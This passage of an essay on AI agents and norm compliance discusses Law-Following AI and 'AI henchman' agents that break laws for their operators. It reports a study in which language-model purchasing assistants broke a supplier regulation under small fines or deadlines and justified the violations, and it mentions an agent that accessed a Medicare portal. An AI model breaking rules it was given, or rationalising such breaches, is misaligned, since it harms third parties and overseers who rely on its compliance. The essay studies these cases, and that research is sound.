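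Agents that enforce norms could do harm, as the false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations showed. The essay also argues that agents should not pressure trading partners to support a political party. It proposes public bodies, which it calls Model Specification Institutions, to decide what agents should treat as a violation. An agent unsure about the official's request could ask such a body before acting, and the answer would come from a jury or a prediction of what a jury would decide.

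### Agents that follow the law

Legal scholars have proposed built-in compliance for a narrower set of rules. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse to break important laws even when their operators tell them to. The proposal is meant for future agents that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert can.

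They contrast a law-following agent with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its operator and breaks the law whenever it expects that to serve him. Sanctions affect a henchman indirectly. If a court can make the operator pay, the henchman has reason to avoid violations that are easy to detect and trace, but it will still commit the others. A law-following agent refuses to break the law even when the violation is unlikely to be detected or traced.

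The proposal has a precedent in the law on human agents. An employee has no duty to obey an unlawful order and is personally liable for obeying one. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law should likewise place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights or making them legal persons. They think courts could often infer what an agent knew or intended from its instructions and its written reasoning. Where courts can't, the law could be based on the act alone. For example, an agent would comply with a law against deceptive selling if it never made false statements to get somebody's property, whatever it knew or intended.

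They emphasise government because sanctions are weakest there. Legal immunities often protect officials and the state from answering for unlawful acts. A human official may also refuse an illegal order, and staffing an office with AI agents that obey illegal orders would remove that safeguard.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open which laws agents should follow and how much legal risk they may take. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their discussions without trying to state a consensus. Existing law may also be too narrow a standard, because an agent could obey every current law and still do harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI systems do them at far greater speed or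 scale.

### Do language models keep a rule that nobody enforces?

Some models already follow a rule without any threat, at least until something in their context competes with it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The company's legal department had added to the instructions an environmental regulation requiring certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for an order of toner cartridges, while an uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner.

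When the instructions stated the regulation as a command and mentioned no penalty, 10 of the 12 models chose a certified supplier every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Five models still complied every time, but others complied much less often. The table gives the percentage of compliant choices for five of the models.

| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine |
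|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 32 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 |

The fine equals the $2,400 that the company saves by breaking the rule, so even a certain fine would only cancel the saving. Under the deterrence condition, a purely calculating buyer should break the rule, and Gemini usually did. It went back to complying every time when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely. Naming a small penalty seems to have led Gemini to treat the rule as something it could pay to break, rather than as an order. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study in which more parents came late after day-care centres began fining them for it.

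A community that relies on built-in compliance may therefore weaken it by adding a token sanction. News of an actual sanction, however, raised compliance. With neutral wording and a small fine, Grok complied 8 per cent of the time, but 92 per cent of the time when it also read that another company had been fined. This gives some support to the claim that agents should treat sanctions as information, although the experiment can't show whether Grok learned more from the news about the norm or about the risk of being fined.

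Deadlines were harder for the models to resist. With neutral wording and a small fine, no model complied with the law more than 9 per cent of the time once an employee said the order was urgent. Even when the researchers told the models to follow all applicable laws whatever the user asked, only Qwen returned to full compliance, and three others stayed at zero.

Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so differences of a few points mean little. The toner purchases were also simulated, and the models were told to watch costs. But the shifts are too large and widespread to be noise, and most companies also work under budgets and deadlines.

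### When breaking a norm is the right response

Perfect compliance would also have drawbacks. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an intelligent agent should be able to break a norm on purpose, because nobody can write rules that fit every situation. The paper distinguishes four kinds of deliberate violation and proposes a different response to each.

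| Kind | Example | What the violator offers | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | No justification, and a hope that nobody notices | A sanction, and a check on how well the monitoring works |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | A reason that others can verify | A record of the breach, but no sanction |
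| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images to change a ban that hampers breast cancer education | An open protest and acceptance of the penalty | A sanction, and a note for whoever reviews the rule |
| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that fines mean nothing to him | No reason at all | A sanction, and no influence on reform |

If a community punished all four the same way, it would penalise the taxi that saved a life and learn nothing from the activists. An agent that never broke a rule would cause a similar loss, since it would never visibly protest a bad rule.

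Slavkovik and colleagues' scheme relies heavily on the reasons that violators give, and a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything. In Okamoto and colleagues' tests, agents mentioned the regulation in 96 per cent of violations, often to explain why they were overriding it. Slavkovik and colleagues would accept a justification only if it is relevant, fits the record and doesn't conflict with reliable evidence. A violation whose justification fails these checks counts as direct disobedience unless it meets the conditions for another category. They have not tested the scheme, and they assume for now that whoever applies it makes no mistakes.

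### The operator who wants a different agent

Built-in compliance protects a community only from agents that have it. An operator can replace a law-abiding purchasing assistant with one that always picks the cheapest supplier, and save $2,400 on every order of toner. O'Keefe and colleagues expect there may be a market for such "henchmen", and a law-abiding competitor who pays $5,200 for the same toner will feel pressure to use one too.

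An operator who trains a model further may also accidentally make it less likely to keep norms, since unrelated bad training data was enough to produce false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations. A customer can't tell from a polite reply whether this has happened.

The community therefore needs some power over the operator. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest fines and liability for people who build or use henchmen. In the most sensitive settings, they would require an operator to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it. They also consider technical measures to stop henchmen from running on large computing systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests that independent authorities could certify an agent's behaviour and that there could be a check that the agent in use is the one they certified. Losing the certificate would then be a sanction, as losing registration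 would be.

Somebody has to enforce all of these measures. If an agent is designed to comply, its operator has to be deterred rather than the agent. This doesn't help when nobody knows who the operator is, as in MJ Rathbun's case.

### Stopping an act or penalising it

A community can also make a violation impossible, so that compliance does not depend on the agent's values or its operator's fear of sanctions. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's example of a speed bump, which slows down even drivers who would willingly pay a fine. Software allows many such constraints. For example, a payment system can block transfers above a limit, and a test environment can cut off internet access.

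Constraints of this kind are most valuable when a penalty would come too late. The agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal read the files, and no fine can undo that. Such constraints also work on an agent that has stopped running by the time anyone complains, and on one whose operator nobody can find.

The main disadvantage of automatic checks is that they act on everyone, including those who would have done nothing wrong. Suppose a linen shop sends 10,000 orders a year and 20 of them are short. An automatic check stops 19 of the 20, but also wrongly delays 1 per cent of the full orders, or about 100. If each delay costs a buyer 5 and each short order costs a buyer 20, the check prevents losses of 380 and causes losses of 500. It would be better to let the orders go and make the shop send the missing bolts and pay a penalty. If a short order costs the buyer 200, the check is worth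 having, because it prevents losses of 3,800 and still causes losses of only 500.

This comparison assumes that the penalty works. If the shop can ignore it or reopen under another name, the check may be the better choice even for small losses. A check also needs a rule stated in advance, whereas buyers can punish a trick nobody had thought of.

Slavkovik and colleagues warn that designers will be tempted to use constraints in place of norms because constraints are so easy to impose in digital environments. People would then be unable to disobey, so they could no longer make exceptions or protest by breaking a rule. Suppose an online marketplace rejects every parcel with fewer bolts of cloth than the customer ordered. A shop that found mildew on two of the ten bolts in an order could not send the other eight, even if the buyer needed them by Friday and was happy to wait for the rest.
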